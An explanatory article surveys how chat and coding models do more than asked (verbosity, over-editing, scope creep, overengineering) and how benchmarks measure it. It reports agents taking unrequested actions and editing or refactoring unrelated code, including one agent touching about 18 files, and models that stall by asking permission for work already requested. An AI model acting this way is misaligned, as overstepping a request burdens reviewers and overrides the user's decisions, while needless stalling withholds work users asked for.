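# Verbosity, Scope Creep and Overengineering in Chat and Coding Models, and How They Are Measured

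## What counts as doing more than was asked?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often do more than they were asked. A model may write three paragraphs when one word would answer the question. Asked to fix one line of a program, it may rewrite the whole function or add a settings file nobody mentioned. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) notes that the excess takes up the reader's time, uses electricity and raises the bill, even when the answer is right. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. Unrequested code changes also make more work for reviewers, who must check every altered line, including lines that had nothing wrong with them.

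Four behaviours account for most of this surplus, and people often confuse their names. Verbosity is text beyond what the user needs for a correct, clear and sufficient answer. Over-editing means changing more existing code than the request requires, even though the result works. Scope creep means adding features, steps or changes the user did not request. Overengineering means giving a solution more structure than the task needs, such as unused options, extra layers or checks for impossible cases.

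Not all researchers use the terms this way. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) uses "patch verbosity" to describe code changes that are too large, though they may contain no prose. In *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, "scope creep" comes from the user. For example, a gym owner asks for a simple booking page, then for payments, subscriptions and analytics, and the model should notice that the job can no longer be done in a weekend. In the usual complaint about coding models, the model expands the job even though the user's request hasn't changed.

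### One request, four replies

A made-up example shows how the four differ. A user has a twelve-line Python script that copies photos into a backup folder and prints a line for each photo. The user asks a model to add a `--quiet` option. A minimal answer is the patch below. A patch, or diff, shows the changes to a codebase line by line, with minus signs marking deleted lines and plus signs marking new ones.

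```diff
 import argparse, pathlib, shutil

-def backup(src, dst):
+def backup(src, dst, quiet):
     for photo in pathlib.Path(src).glob("*.jpg"):
-        print("copying", photo.name)
+        if not quiet:
+            print("copying", photo.name)
         shutil.copy(photo, dst)

 p = argparse.ArgumentParser()
 p.add_argument("src")
 p.add_argument("dst")
+p.add_argument("--quiet", action="store_true")
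 a = p.parse_args()
-backup(a.src, a.dst)
+backup(a.src, a.dst, a.quiet)
```

The change removes three lines and adds five. The new option silences the progress lines and leaves the rest of the script unchanged. Three other replies would work equally well.

| Reply | What it contains beyond the minimal patch | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal patch | Nothing | None |
| Refactoring patch | Renames `backup` to `copy_photos`, moves the last five lines into a `main()` function, rewrites the print statement in another style | Over-editing |
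| Configuration patch | A `Settings` class that reads one of five output levels from the command line, an environment variable or a configuration file | Overengineering and scope creep |
| Minimal patch with an essay | A page on how the option works, two alternatives, testing advice and an offer to add a log file | Verbosity |

The configuration patch shows both scope creep and overengineering, which is common, but either can occur alone. If the model had added a `--dry-run` option nobody requested in three plain lines, that would be scope creep without overengineering. It would be only overengineering if the model had added just the requested `--quiet` option but built it from an unnecessary abstract `OutputPolicy` class with two subclasses.

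Working definitions in the software industry tend to combine scope creep and overengineering. *Google's Engineering Practices* quotes Google's guidance for code reviewers, which counts as over-engineering both code that is more generic than necessary and functionality the system does not currently need. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use the Claude models, also groups extra files, unnecessary abstractions and unrequested flexibility under one heading, but the sample instruction that follows has separate rules for scope, documentation, defensive code and abstractions.

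Over-editing and overengineering are easier to tell apart. The refactoring patch changes working code but adds no capability and little structure. Programmers call their rule against building ahead of need "yagni", short for "you aren't gonna need it". Fowler (2015), in *Yagni*, argues that refactoring does not break this rule, because refactoring makes code easier to change later. A "presumptive feature", meaning code for a capability that is not yet in use, does break it, as does any abstraction added to support one. Fowler lists four problems with such code: it takes work to build, delays something more useful, complicates all later work, and needs repair if it turns out wrong.

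A model that writes code almost for free removes most of the first cost but leaves the other three. Kent Beck, the programmer whose conversation with a colleague gave the rule its name, makes a similar argument in *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, a post whose main text Beck had a model write. The post argues that even a correct guess about the future loses money, because the team commits before it has the facts and spends money before the feature can earn any.

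Two standard scores measure the structural complexity of code. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code, which is one more than the number of branching points. Cognitive complexity is meant to reflect how hard the code is for a person to follow, so it adds a point for each break in the straight-line flow and further points when one break is nested inside another. The minimal patch puts an `if` inside a loop, which raises the cyclomatic complexity of `backup` from 2 to 3 and its cognitive complexity from 1 to 3. Even necessary code adds complexity, so a high score is evidence of overengineering only when compared with a simpler version that does the same job.

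*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a case of scope creep in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The issue requested one new argument, `header_rows`, for the code that writes one kind of text table. A model working alone produced a 24-line patch that passed the tests. In a second set-up, a reviewer model and a critic model first exchanged critiques of the plan. The reviewer's comments included the question of what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The critic did not rule this out of scope, and the main agent wrote a new `read()` method and deleted an existing class variable. The resulting patch was 32 lines long and failed the tests. This is a single case, but it shows how a sensible-sounding question about a use the issue didn't mention can lead to code that nobody requested.

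In all of these cases, the excess is in the output the model delivers. An agent, a model that runs commands and edits files on its own, can also take extra actions, such as deleting an unrelated file while adding the option. An action like this, which goes beyond what the user authorised, is called an overeager action.

### Excess compared with what?

Suppose the minimal patch had one more line, which lists `--quiet` in the project's README. The user did not explicitly ask for it, but many users would want it. A human developer's reference patch might or might not include it, and no test would fail without it. Whether the line is excess depends on which of these four standards one applies.

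The user's words are the easiest standard to check, but they leave the most unsaid. "Quiet" doesn't specify whether to hide error messages along with the progress lines, and a literal reader could silence both. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, says that a model should follow the letter and the spirit of instructions, and that an agent should fill in missing details while controlling its side effects. The October 2025 version of the rules (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes the files. It recommends that the assistant work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask where necessary.

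Users care whether an answer fits their likely intent, but nobody can observe intent directly. Researchers approximate it by asking people which of two answers they prefer, or by using an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. Preference training uses the same kind of judgement to train a model towards answers that people or a learned scoring model rate higher. Such raters are known to prefer longer answers at equal quality, which is called length bias, so they can reward the excess they are supposed to detect.

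A reference answer gives a firmer baseline for measuring excess. For each question in their benchmark, Borisov and colleagues write a minimal sufficient answer, which is the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. For the capital of France, it is "Paris". They argue that without such a baseline, a length count would mix necessary content with padding. The method suits only questions with a stable short answer, and they revise or drop items when reviewers keep disagreeing about what is sufficient.

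For code, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) damage a working function in one or two known places in *When Models Edit Too Much*. The reference is the edit that undoes the damage, which is the smallest intended fix. They leave out refactoring and new features, where the request may call for a broad rewrite.

For real bugs, *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) uses the human developer's patch as the reference. It computes a "bloat ratio", the length of the model's patch in characters divided by the length of the human one, excluding test files and non-Python files. A 600-character patch against a 400-character reference has a ratio of 1.5. However, the human patch is one person's solution, and another competent developer might have written a longer one for good reasons.

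Tests are the fourth standard. An oracle is the check, usually a test suite, that decides whether a version of the code is acceptable. Pass@1 is the share of tasks for which a model's first attempt passes all tests. The most familiar benchmark for changes to whole codebases is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 Python tasks taken from real GitHub issues. Each task has some tests that fail before the fix and should pass after it, and others that already pass and must still pass afterward. The resolve rate is the share of such repository tasks for which an agent's final patch passes the task's tests. It measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools, files and instructions and runs it as an agent, such as GitHub's Copilot CLI.

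Task size matters for any measure of excess. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports that reference patches in SWE-bench Verified change an average of 13.3 lines in 1.20 files, compared with 730.2 lines in 7.24 files for 25 tasks chosen from DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of longer tasks. Ten surplus lines would add 75% to an average patch in the first group and about 1% in the second.

Pass@1 and resolve rate don't measure excess by themselves, since all four replies to the `--quiet` request would pass. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) detects excess by undoing one block of a patch at a time and rerunning the tests. If they still pass, the block counts as unneeded. The minimal patch above has two blocks under the paper's rules, one in the function and one at the bottom of the script. Undoing either makes the script crash, so both count as needed.

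The patch is still not the smallest possible. The function could read `a.quiet` directly from the variable outside it, which would halve the number of changed lines but tie the function to this one script. Few reviewers would call that an improvement. Finding the smallest patch means searching through combinations of edits, which Goel and colleagues consider infeasible for a whole repository, so they settle for a patch from which no single block can be removed.

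The check can undercount or overcount excess code. The refactoring patch renames a function both where the script defines it and where the script calls it. Restoring only one of the two names breaks the script, so both blocks count as needed, although the whole renaming could be removed. The check can also count wanted code as unneeded, because tests don't cover everything people want. In human developers' own patches on SWE-bench Verified, the tests alone marked 33% of the code blocks as unneeded. Goel and colleagues therefore treat the unneeded share as an upper bound on true excess. Passing the tests is also weak evidence because, according to Luo and colleagues, it shows that a patch is plausible but doesn't prove it correct.

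Each of these standards also has to treat doing too little as an error. A patch that adds `--quiet` to the list of options but never checks whether it is set is very short and useless. Anthropic warns that a user who writes "can you suggest some changes" may get only suggestions, even when the user meant the model to make the changes. A measure that rewarded only small size would favour such replies, so Zhu and colleagues compute the size of an edit only for repairs that pass the tests. Otherwise, a weak model that returned the broken function unchanged would appear to edit carefully.

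### Visible text and hidden reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and developers cannot turn this step off on some of them, such as Claude Opus 5.5. Reasoning tokens add cost and delay, but the user can use the answer without reading them. Verbosity concerns the text that the user sees, so Borisov and colleagues measure only that text.

The length of a model's reasoning and the length of its visible reply can vary independently. Developers can set a Claude model's effort level, and higher effort produces more reasoning. But Anthropic reports that for Claude Opus 5, changing the effort level does not reliably change the length of the visible reply. A one-word answer may follow pages of reasoning, so the total number of output tokens is a poor measure of how wordy the answer is.

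For coding agents, the visible part includes progress messages, the final report, and comments in the code. Studies differ on whether comments count as excess. Luo and colleagues list comments that explain the fix among the ways a patch becomes inflated, while Zhu and colleagues remove comments before measuring an edit.

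## What do developers and AI companies report?

AI companies admit most plainly in their prompting guides that their models do more than users ask. Anthropic's guides are the most specific. It publishes one for most new models, describing how the model differs from its predecessors and which habits developers may want to correct. Those habits have changed from model to model, sometimes towards doing too little.

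| Claude model | Length of its text | Scope of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | – | Overengineers |
| Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | Varies with the task | Keeps to the literal request |
| Fable 5 | Elaborates too much, especially at high effort | Tidies code unasked at high effort |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Longer than earlier Opus models | Can add steps |
| Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Few progress updates, sometimes dense prose | Adds fixes and tests, but may also stop early |

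### From one Claude model to the next

In October 2025 Anthropic told customers that its Claude 4 models, such as Sonnet 4.5, followed instructions more precisely than earlier ones. Customers who had liked the old "above and beyond" behaviour might now have to ask for it. But Anthropic describes the next two Opus models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, as prone to overengineering. Opus 4.6 also explores a good deal before it starts, and may follow several lines of research that nobody requested. It readily hands work to subagents, which are further model instances that each take on part of a job, even where a simple text search would be faster.

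According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, Opus 4.8 is more literal and does not infer requests the user didn't make. A developer who wants a formatting rule to apply to every section has to say so. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes Sonnet 5 in almost the same words. At low and medium effort, both models keep to what the user asked, but they may think too little on moderately complex tasks.

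Many developers tell a model reviewing their code not to nitpick, or to report only serious problems. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.8 may take such instructions literally, investigating the code as thoroughly as before but leaving out the bugs it considers too minor. The developer sees a shorter review and may wrongly conclude that the model has become worse at finding bugs.

Several kinds of excess returned with Fable 5, mostly at higher effort. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* lists surveys of options the model won't pursue, long explanations of root causes, elaborately structured descriptions of code changes, and comments that narrate what the next line does. The model may also tidy or refactor code unasked, and it occasionally takes a separate action nobody requested, such as drafting an email or making a backup branch. Yet the same guide lists staying in scope among the model's improvements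 in financial analysis, spreadsheets, slides and documents. Anthropic evidently thinks that how well a model stays in scope depends on the kind of work and the effort setting.

With Opus 5, length became a general complaint. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* reports that the model's answers run longer than those of earlier Opus models, and treats three other kinds of length separately:

- During agent work, the model tends to announce what it is about to do, and its messages are often longer than before.
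- Reports and summaries that it saves as files are often longer too.
- It comments on corrections to its own earlier statements more than its predecessors did, including slips that make no difference to the user.

A developer who shortens the chat replies may therefore still receive a padded report.

Opus 5 can also widen a task, either by adding steps or by applying its own judgement about what the task should be. In the second case, the user may receive different work from what they requested. The model also checks its own work without being told to, so it verifies too much if a developer's prompt also instructs it to do a final check. Anthropic advises removing such instructions and says this saves tokens without lowering quality.

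Fable 5.1 sometimes says or does too little, and sometimes does more than the user asked. During long agent runs it writes fewer updates than Fable 5, so users may wait minutes without an update and then receive a message covering only the last step. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* adds that the model sometimes describes the next step instead of taking it, or asks permission for work the user has already requested. But when asked to build an open-ended feature, it may repair nearby code, extend behaviour the task didn't mention, or add more test files than the change warrants.

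It is also more likely than Fable 5 to rewrite a whole text file when a small edit would do. Unlike over-editing, this usually produces the same file as a small edit would, according to Anthropic, so a reviewer would see the same small diff. But the model wastes time and tokens reproducing text that didn't change. At the highest effort settings, it can also draft much of a long document in its reasoning and then write it again as the reply.

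These subjects still come up with the newest models. Anthropic's overview of model differences lists "initiative and scope" for Sonnet 5.5, and "code ownership", "approvals" and "caution that builds up" for Fable 5.2. For the smaller Haiku 5.5, the list includes stopping early in long agent prompts. The labels only name topics, so "initiative and scope" could refer to too much initiative or too little.

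### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's guidance is less direct about its models' faults. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advised developers of coding agents to be explicit about code reuse, tests, what counts as finished, and when to continue or ask for help. This advice indicates where a model's behavior may differ from what a developer wants, but not whether the model tends to do too much or too little.

OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models in November 2026. Its *Using GPT-6.2* describes Astra, the stronger of the two models, as more concise by default than earlier ones, and suggests that developers reconsider any instruction to "be concise" left over in their prompts. The scope problem it reports is that Astra may hesitate when the user's intent is unclear, proposing a next step and waiting for confirmation.

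The guide's sample prompt for coding nevertheless includes rules to reuse existing code, skip new tests unless there is a specific reason for them, and avoid needless helper functions and classes. OpenAI presents its sample prompts as addressing behaviours seen in the GPT-6.2 models, which suggests that surplus tests and abstractions still occur. This inference is weak because OpenAI also says that Astra tends to write more efficient code than its predecessors, and it introduces the coding prompt as a way to describe a project's conventions.

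One prompt for web design tells the model to remove decorative numbering, filler badges, redundant headings and text that repeats what the screen already makes clear. This kind of padding is in the product itself, so it reaches people who never see the conversation with the model. Measures of verbosity that cover only chat replies would miss it.

### Few measurements in the system cards

Companies publish most of their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, spans hundreds of pages and covers topics from cybersecurity to spreadsheets. It has a section on "lazy investigation", but no section title mentions verbosity or overengineering. It does report that in multi-turn safety tests, Opus 5's replies tended to be longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, where the aim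 is to make a risky activity less dangerous.

That finding is more informative than its size suggests, because Anthropic judges the length against what the situation needed. The prompting guide says only that Opus 5 gives longer answers than earlier Opus models. Longer answers could be an improvement if the earlier ones left out something useful, although Anthropic's advice on shortening Opus 5's answers suggests that many customers would disagree.

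Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports that the model is less likely than previous ones to ignore explicit constraints. The prompting guide similarly says that the model responds well when told what to leave out. Neither statement covers how the model behaves when the user sets no limits. A model can obey every stated constraint and still add test files that the user didn't ask for.

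### What the companies count as the right amount

The guides also describe what Anthropic and OpenAI consider good work. These norms are more specific than OpenAI's general rule that a model should follow the letter and spirit of an instruction.

Anthropic advises leaving a detail out of a report if it wouldn't change what the reader does next. It also says a model should not save space by writing in fragments, abbreviations and arrows, because being readable matters more than being brief. OpenAI similarly says that fewer lines, shorter variable names and dense one-line expressions don't make a program simple. A lower word or line count can therefore mean more work for the reader.

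OpenAI and Anthropic both want a final report that makes sense on its own. OpenAI wants this because the interface may collapse earlier progress updates once the final answer appears, and Anthropic recommends a closing recap for readers who see only the last message. Whether the recap is padding depends partly on what the reader has already seen. Someone who followed the work live will find it repetitive, but it may be the shortest sufficient answer for someone who left the agent running and came back an hour later.

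Anthropic defines the scope of a task as the user's request or a plan the user has approved. The model should not narrow or widen that scope without saying so. If it notices something else worth doing, it should suggest it at the end.

For example, the photo-backup script from the previous section copies only files whose names end in `.jpg`, so it misses photos that end in `.jpeg`. If a model notices this while adding `--quiet`, the user would probably like to know. Under Anthropic's rule, the model should mention the gap in its report and leave that line of code alone. The user can then approve a fix with a one-word reply.

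When a request has more than one reading, Anthropic wants the model to make routine decisions itself and ask only if the readings would lead to materially different work. If the user is only describing a problem or thinking aloud, Anthropic wants the model to give just an assessment until the user requests a fix. OpenAI likewise asks its models to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them, but to stop before significantly changing the scope or taking an irreversible action.

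Anthropic and OpenAI offer most of these rules as text that developers can add to their prompts. The rules show what the companies consider good behaviour, and that they do not expect their models to behave that way reliably by default.

The rules can conflict. One of OpenAI's sample prompts tells the model to persist until it has met every part of the request, and lists creating a draft pull request (a proposed set of code changes for others to review) as an example of a step it may take on its own. A user who wanted only a local fix could reasonably find that excessive. Similarly, Anthropic acknowledges that its own text discouraging the model from stopping early can make Fable 5.1 less likely to ask about an ambiguous request, so the model will more often have to guess.

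AI companies also don't always want models to do the minimum. Anthropic recommends that users who want an ambitious analytics dashboard ask for as many relevant features as possible and tell the model to go beyond the basics. The right amount of work depends on what the user says they want. If a user asks only for "an analytics dashboard", the model has to estimate how much they want, and two users could send the same request while wanting very different amounts of work.

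### Patterns in developers' accounts

Developers often complain that models make unrequested repairs to neighbouring code. In *Claude Code scope drift*, Zac describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to fix a bug. The agent fixes it, but also refactors two adjacent functions, updates a test that wasn't broken and adds a comment on why the old approach was inferior. Zac argues that a model reading a function to find one bug also finds dead code, inconsistent names and weak error handling, and treats dealing with them as part of being helpful. Zac considers this often acceptable when the user and the model exchange frequent messages, but an agent working alone can accumulate many such changes before anyone objects.

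A larger case appears in the forum thread *Linear @Cursor cloud agent (Sonnet 4.5) makes overly broad edits*. Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI agents, and Linear is a tool for tracking tasks. A user who started a Cursor agent from Linear reported that it edited about 18 files when they expected one or two. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, called this expected behaviour. The company designs its cloud agents to finish a task without asking further questions, run the tests and leave the code in a working state. They are therefore more likely to fix unrelated errors and clean up or reformat code. The agent inside the editor, running the same Sonnet 4.5 model, keeps closer to the request.

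Code built for needs that nobody stated is a different pattern, since it may leave existing code untouched. The companies' descriptions are the best evidence for it here. Anthropic mentions unrequested flexibility in its account of Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In its suggested text for Fable 5, it forbids fallbacks for situations that cannot arise and compatibility layers for old code when the model could simply change the code. Each of these additions can look prudent. The problems that Fowler described, such as making all later work more complicated, appear only after the reviewer has approved the patch.

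A third group is surplus checking, which includes Opus 5's repeated verification and Fable 5.1's extra test files. This is less clearly a fault than the others, because tests and checks catch mistakes, and Anthropic says that temporary files a model uses as a scratchpad can improve its coding results. But a useful check can still leave something unwanted behind, such as a one-off test script that the model commits to the codebase and other people must maintain.

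Some complaints about models' text are that it is too long, and others are that it is hard to follow. The blogger desty writes that after Fable 5 has worked for a while, its reports shrink into chains of arrows and references to reasoning the user never saw. Anthropic describes the same behavior. Such a report may be short and still waste the reader's time, so a developer might reasonably ask for a longer one.

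Some users miss unrequested extras when a model stops providing them. The website i-SCOOP says that Opus 4.7 no longer points out problems it was not asked about, as Opus 4.6 did by default. The website suggests asking for such observations at the end of a task. The software developer Addy Osmani praises Fable 5 for this kind of initiative, comparing it to a colleague who notices what you didn't. Osmani reports that it solved a bug in video-call software that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had both missed, and that it worked out obscure corner cases of a mathematical routine without being told how to handle them.

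This praise only partly conflicts with the complaints. Osmani's examples concern problems the model had to solve to get a correct result, whereas Zac's agent had already fixed the bug when it moved on to the neighbouring functions. The i-SCOOP example comes closer to conflicting with them, because an unrequested observation takes time to read and may not be useful. Anthropic's preferred compromise, reporting the extra finding without acting on it, would meet much of both demands but would still lengthen the answer.

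### How much weight the accounts can bear

The companies' statements are good evidence that these behaviours exist. Anthropic has little commercial reason to tell customers that its models overengineer, and it can observe far more use than any individual developer. Zac and the Cursor user independently describe the same behaviours. But the statements don't establish how often the behaviours occur. Phrases such as "can expand" and "sometimes more" could describe a model that expands the scope of one task in five or one in five hundred, and a guide to correcting problems naturally covers mostly the cases that need correction.

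Forum posts have a stronger selection problem, because a developer whose agent changes only the two files it should has no reason to start a thread. The count of 18 files also doesn't show how many of the changes were unnecessary. If the user's expectation was right, the agent changed 9 to 18 times as many files as necessary, but some tasks need more changes than the person requesting them foresaw.

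The same case shows why blaming the model alone is risky. Sonnet 4.5 made broad edits as a cloud agent, while the reply described narrower behaviour from the same model in the editor. Anthropic also says that users might have to ask Claude 4 models, including Sonnet 4.5, for extra work. Both accounts can be true if Cursor's harness pushed the model towards completeness.

Old prompts can mislead users in a similar way. Developers often keep their instructions when they switch to a new model, including instructions meant to make a weaker model work harder. Anthropic reports that a line such as "if in doubt, use" a given tool now causes overuse on Opus 4.6. Instructions to hold back findings until the end, which developers wrote for talkative models, can make Fable 5.1 quieter than they want. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that inherited prompts often prescribe too much of the process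 and can produce mechanical answers. If a new model says or does too much after an upgrade, the cause may be a change in the model, an old instruction that it now follows more faithfully, or both. Running the new model once without the inherited prompt would help to separate these causes.

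## How is excess length in chat answers measured?

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 writes longer answers than earlier Opus models, but some of the added text may be useful. To measure excess, researchers need a standard for how much is enough and a unit for counting the rest. YapBench, a benchmark that Borisov and colleagues released in January 2026, uses only prompts for which a very short reply is enough, and counts how many characters a model writes beyond that reply.

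### How YapBench works

Each item consists of a prompt, a minimal sufficient answer and a category. The 304 prompts are all in English.

| Category | Prompts | Example prompt | Minimal sufficient answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear or empty input | 60 | `:):):)` | Could you clarify your question? |
| Short factual question | 126 | Who wrote 1984? | George Orwell |
| One-line coding task | 118 | Count lines in file.txt using wc | `wc -l file.txt` |

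The unclear inputs also include complaints without details ("it doesn't work"), plain thanks, and bare numbers such as 42. The right reply is a short clarifying question or an acknowledgement such as "You're welcome."

Borisov and colleagues wrote the reference answers themselves. They shortened each one until any further cut would have made it wrong or unclear. Where several short answers were correct, they chose the most common one.

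The score for one answer is called YapScore:

```
YapScore = max(0, L − B)
```

L is the length of the model's answer and B is the length of the reference, both in characters. Borisov and colleagues count characters because models divide text into tokens differently. The count excludes formatting symbols and hidden reasoning.

Suppose a model answers the question about *1984* with "George Orwell wrote it, and it came out in 1949." This answer has 48 characters and the reference has 13, so its YapScore is 35. The answer "Orwell" is shorter than the reference and scores 0, because YapScore can't be negative.

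Borisov and colleagues calculate a model's overall score, the YapIndex, by averaging its median YapScores from the three categories. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, has medians of 18, 36 and 14, so its YapIndex is 22.7. Each category counts equally, although there are twice as many factual questions as unclear inputs.

The median keeps a few very long answers from dominating the result, but it can also hide long answers when they are common. A model could write a full page in reply to 40% of the prompts in a category and still have a low median if its other answers were short.

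A separate measure, YapTax, estimates the cost of the excess tokens. It multiplies the surplus output tokens in each answer by the model's price per token and gives the average cost per 1,000 prompts. For example, a model that writes 100 surplus tokens per answer at $10 per million tokens has a YapTax of $1.

At prices from 31 December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest YapTax, at $2.71. GPT-4 had the third-lowest YapIndex but the ninth-highest YapTax, at $1.39. A concise model can waste more money than a wordy one if its tokens are expensive. YapTax also uses the mean, so occasional long answers raise it more than they raise the YapIndex.

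### Results for 76 models

The results cover 76 entries, some of which are the same model with reasoning on and off. Borisov and colleagues sent the prompts without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), so products such as ChatGPT may behave differently from the models they tested.

| Model | YapIndex | Unclear input | Factual question | Coding task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
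| GPT-3.5 Turbo (lowest) | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 426.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 (highest) | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

The highest score is 63 times the lowest. The median YapIndex is about 270 characters, or roughly 45 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would spend about 11 seconds on that excess and a minute on GLM-4.5's.

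Many neighbouring ranks are uncertain. To estimate the margins of error, Borisov and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from the prompts and recalculated the scores each time. GLM-4.7 ranks fourth with a YapIndex of 66.3, give or take 40.8, so its true rank could be from about second to fifteenth.

A model can be concise in one category and wordy in another. GPT-5 has the lowest score on factual questions, but it writes far more than necessary when the input is unclear. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite adds a median of 42.5 extra characters when the answer is a fact and 936 when it is a line of code.

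The excess takes a different form in each category. Gemini 3 Flash replied to "42" with an essay covering molybdenum, rainbows, the baseball player Jackie Robinson and character codes. When asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek-V3.2 also covered mass production and the 1945 Nobel Prize. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the command `git status` and added sample output and a list of variations.

Turning on reasoning has no consistent effect on excess length in the visible answer. It barely changed GPT-5.2's YapIndex (from 86.8 to 89.8), halved DeepSeek-V3.2's (from 426 to 215) and tripled Qwen Plus's (from 267 to 800).

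### What YapScore leaves out

Borisov and colleagues decided what counted as a sufficient answer through internal review, without asking a panel of users. This hardly matters for most capitals and chemical symbols, but their paper gives the reference answer for the freezing point of water as "0°C" in one place and "0" in another.

What counts as excess is more debatable when the input is unclear. A user who types "42" may be referring to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where 42 is the answer to the ultimate question. GPT-5.2 mentioned the joke and then asked for context in case the user meant something else. YapScore counts nearly all of that reply as excess, although some users would prefer it to "Could you clarify your question?"

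A wrong answer can get a perfect YapScore of 0. "Aldous Huxley" would, because it has 13 characters, the same number as the correct answer, "George Orwell". Borisov and colleagues didn't check whether answers were correct because, they reasoned, almost any current model can handle such easy prompts. That is plausible for questions about capital cities, but less certain for search patterns and shell commands, where one wrong symbol can change the result.

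The score also counts every character of padding equally, whether the padding is harmful, like a false statement, or harmless, like a polite closing line. When asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, but then falsely added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger.

Character count is only a rough guide to reading effort. A reader can skip extra facts after the answer "Jupiter" more easily than an introduction before it. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) found that about 19% of the responses they examined did not begin with the essential answer. Most of these opened with conversational text. Readers of the rest could usually have stopped early, if they knew they already had the answer.

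### What the extra text contains

Poddar and colleagues also examined what the extra text consists of. They first gave 12 models 1,024 questions from each of five datasets and compared the models' answers with the datasets' reference answers. People wrote most of the reference answers, but one dataset took them from Google's search results.

Almost every model wrote more than the reference. On questions about tweets, GPT-4o mini averaged 22.8 tokens against an average reference of 4. On a broader set of instructions, it averaged 123 tokens against 68. Dividing by the reference length gives a much larger result for the tweet questions, where one polite sentence is enough to make a four-token answer several times longer. YapScore avoids this problem by subtracting the reference length instead.

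Microsoft's Phi-3 mini averaged 1,672 tokens on the tweet questions, more than 400 times the length of the reference answers. Its average was above 1,200 on all five datasets, and the researchers capped answers at 2,000 tokens. The model probably often failed to stop writing, which is a different fault from giving too much detail.

Poddar and colleagues defined six kinds of text after reading 300 responses. Two of the researchers then marked up another 500 responses from ten of the models. The table shows the average share of each kind, with made-up examples for the question about *1984*.

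| Kind of text | Share of the response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | 42% | "George Orwell" |
| Additional helpful information | 21% | "It came out in 1949." |
| Irrelevant information | 18% | "London has many bookshops." |
| Reasoning or explanation | 11.5% | "His name is on the title page, so he is the author." |
| Conversational text | 5.2% | "I hope that helps!" |
| Redundant information | about 2% | "So the author is George Orwell." |

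How much of this is excess depends on what the user wants. Few readers would miss the irrelevant, conversational and redundant text, which makes up about a quarter of the average response. Counting everything beyond the minimal answer raises the figure to 58%, but that includes facts and explanations some users would value. Poddar and colleagues consider these extras pleasant but unnecessary, and favour minimal answers by default because longer ones use more energy.

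The 18% figure for irrelevant text depends heavily on the choice of models. Phi-3 and Llama 3 models produced a lot of it, while the GPT models mostly gave minimal answers with some additional information. The share could be much lower for a leading model today.

The labels are fairly reliable. Both annotators marked the first 50 responses, and their agreement score was 0.764, where 1 would be perfect. They disagreed mostly about redundancy, because one sentence can both repeat the answer and add a new fact. As with YapScore, correctness doesn't affect the result, so the response "Aldous Huxley" would count as 100% minimal answer even if it were wrong.

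### Counting surplus facts

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) measures excess in answers by counting facts. Its dataset has 22,066 questions and reference answers about British public services, such as taxes and benefits, which a language model generated from the government website gov.uk.

A second model splits both the reference and the tested model's answer into small factual statements. The verbosity measure, ΔK ("delta K"), is the difference between the two counts:

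```
ΔK = facts in the model's answer − facts in the reference
```

If the reference contains 10 facts and the answer contains 18, ΔK is +8. Polite phrases and headings don't change ΔK because they contain no facts.

All 11 models gave more facts than the reference on average, from 5.4 more for Gemini 3 Flash to 16.6 more for Claude Haiku 4.5. Showing the models three sample questions with answers lowered this surplus (ΔK) for six and raised it for the other five, so uncertainty about the expected format doesn't seem to explain most of the surplus.

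ΔK can miss serious faults. If an answer leaves out four of ten necessary facts and includes four irrelevant ones, its ΔK is 0. Majithia and colleagues therefore also report F1@K, which combines two shares:

- Precision is the share of the model's statements that the reference supports.
- Recall is the number of supported statements divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1.

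F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the example, both are 6/10, so F1@K is 0.6. A short answer with no supported statements scores 0, so this pair of measures is better than YapScore at detecting short wrong answers.

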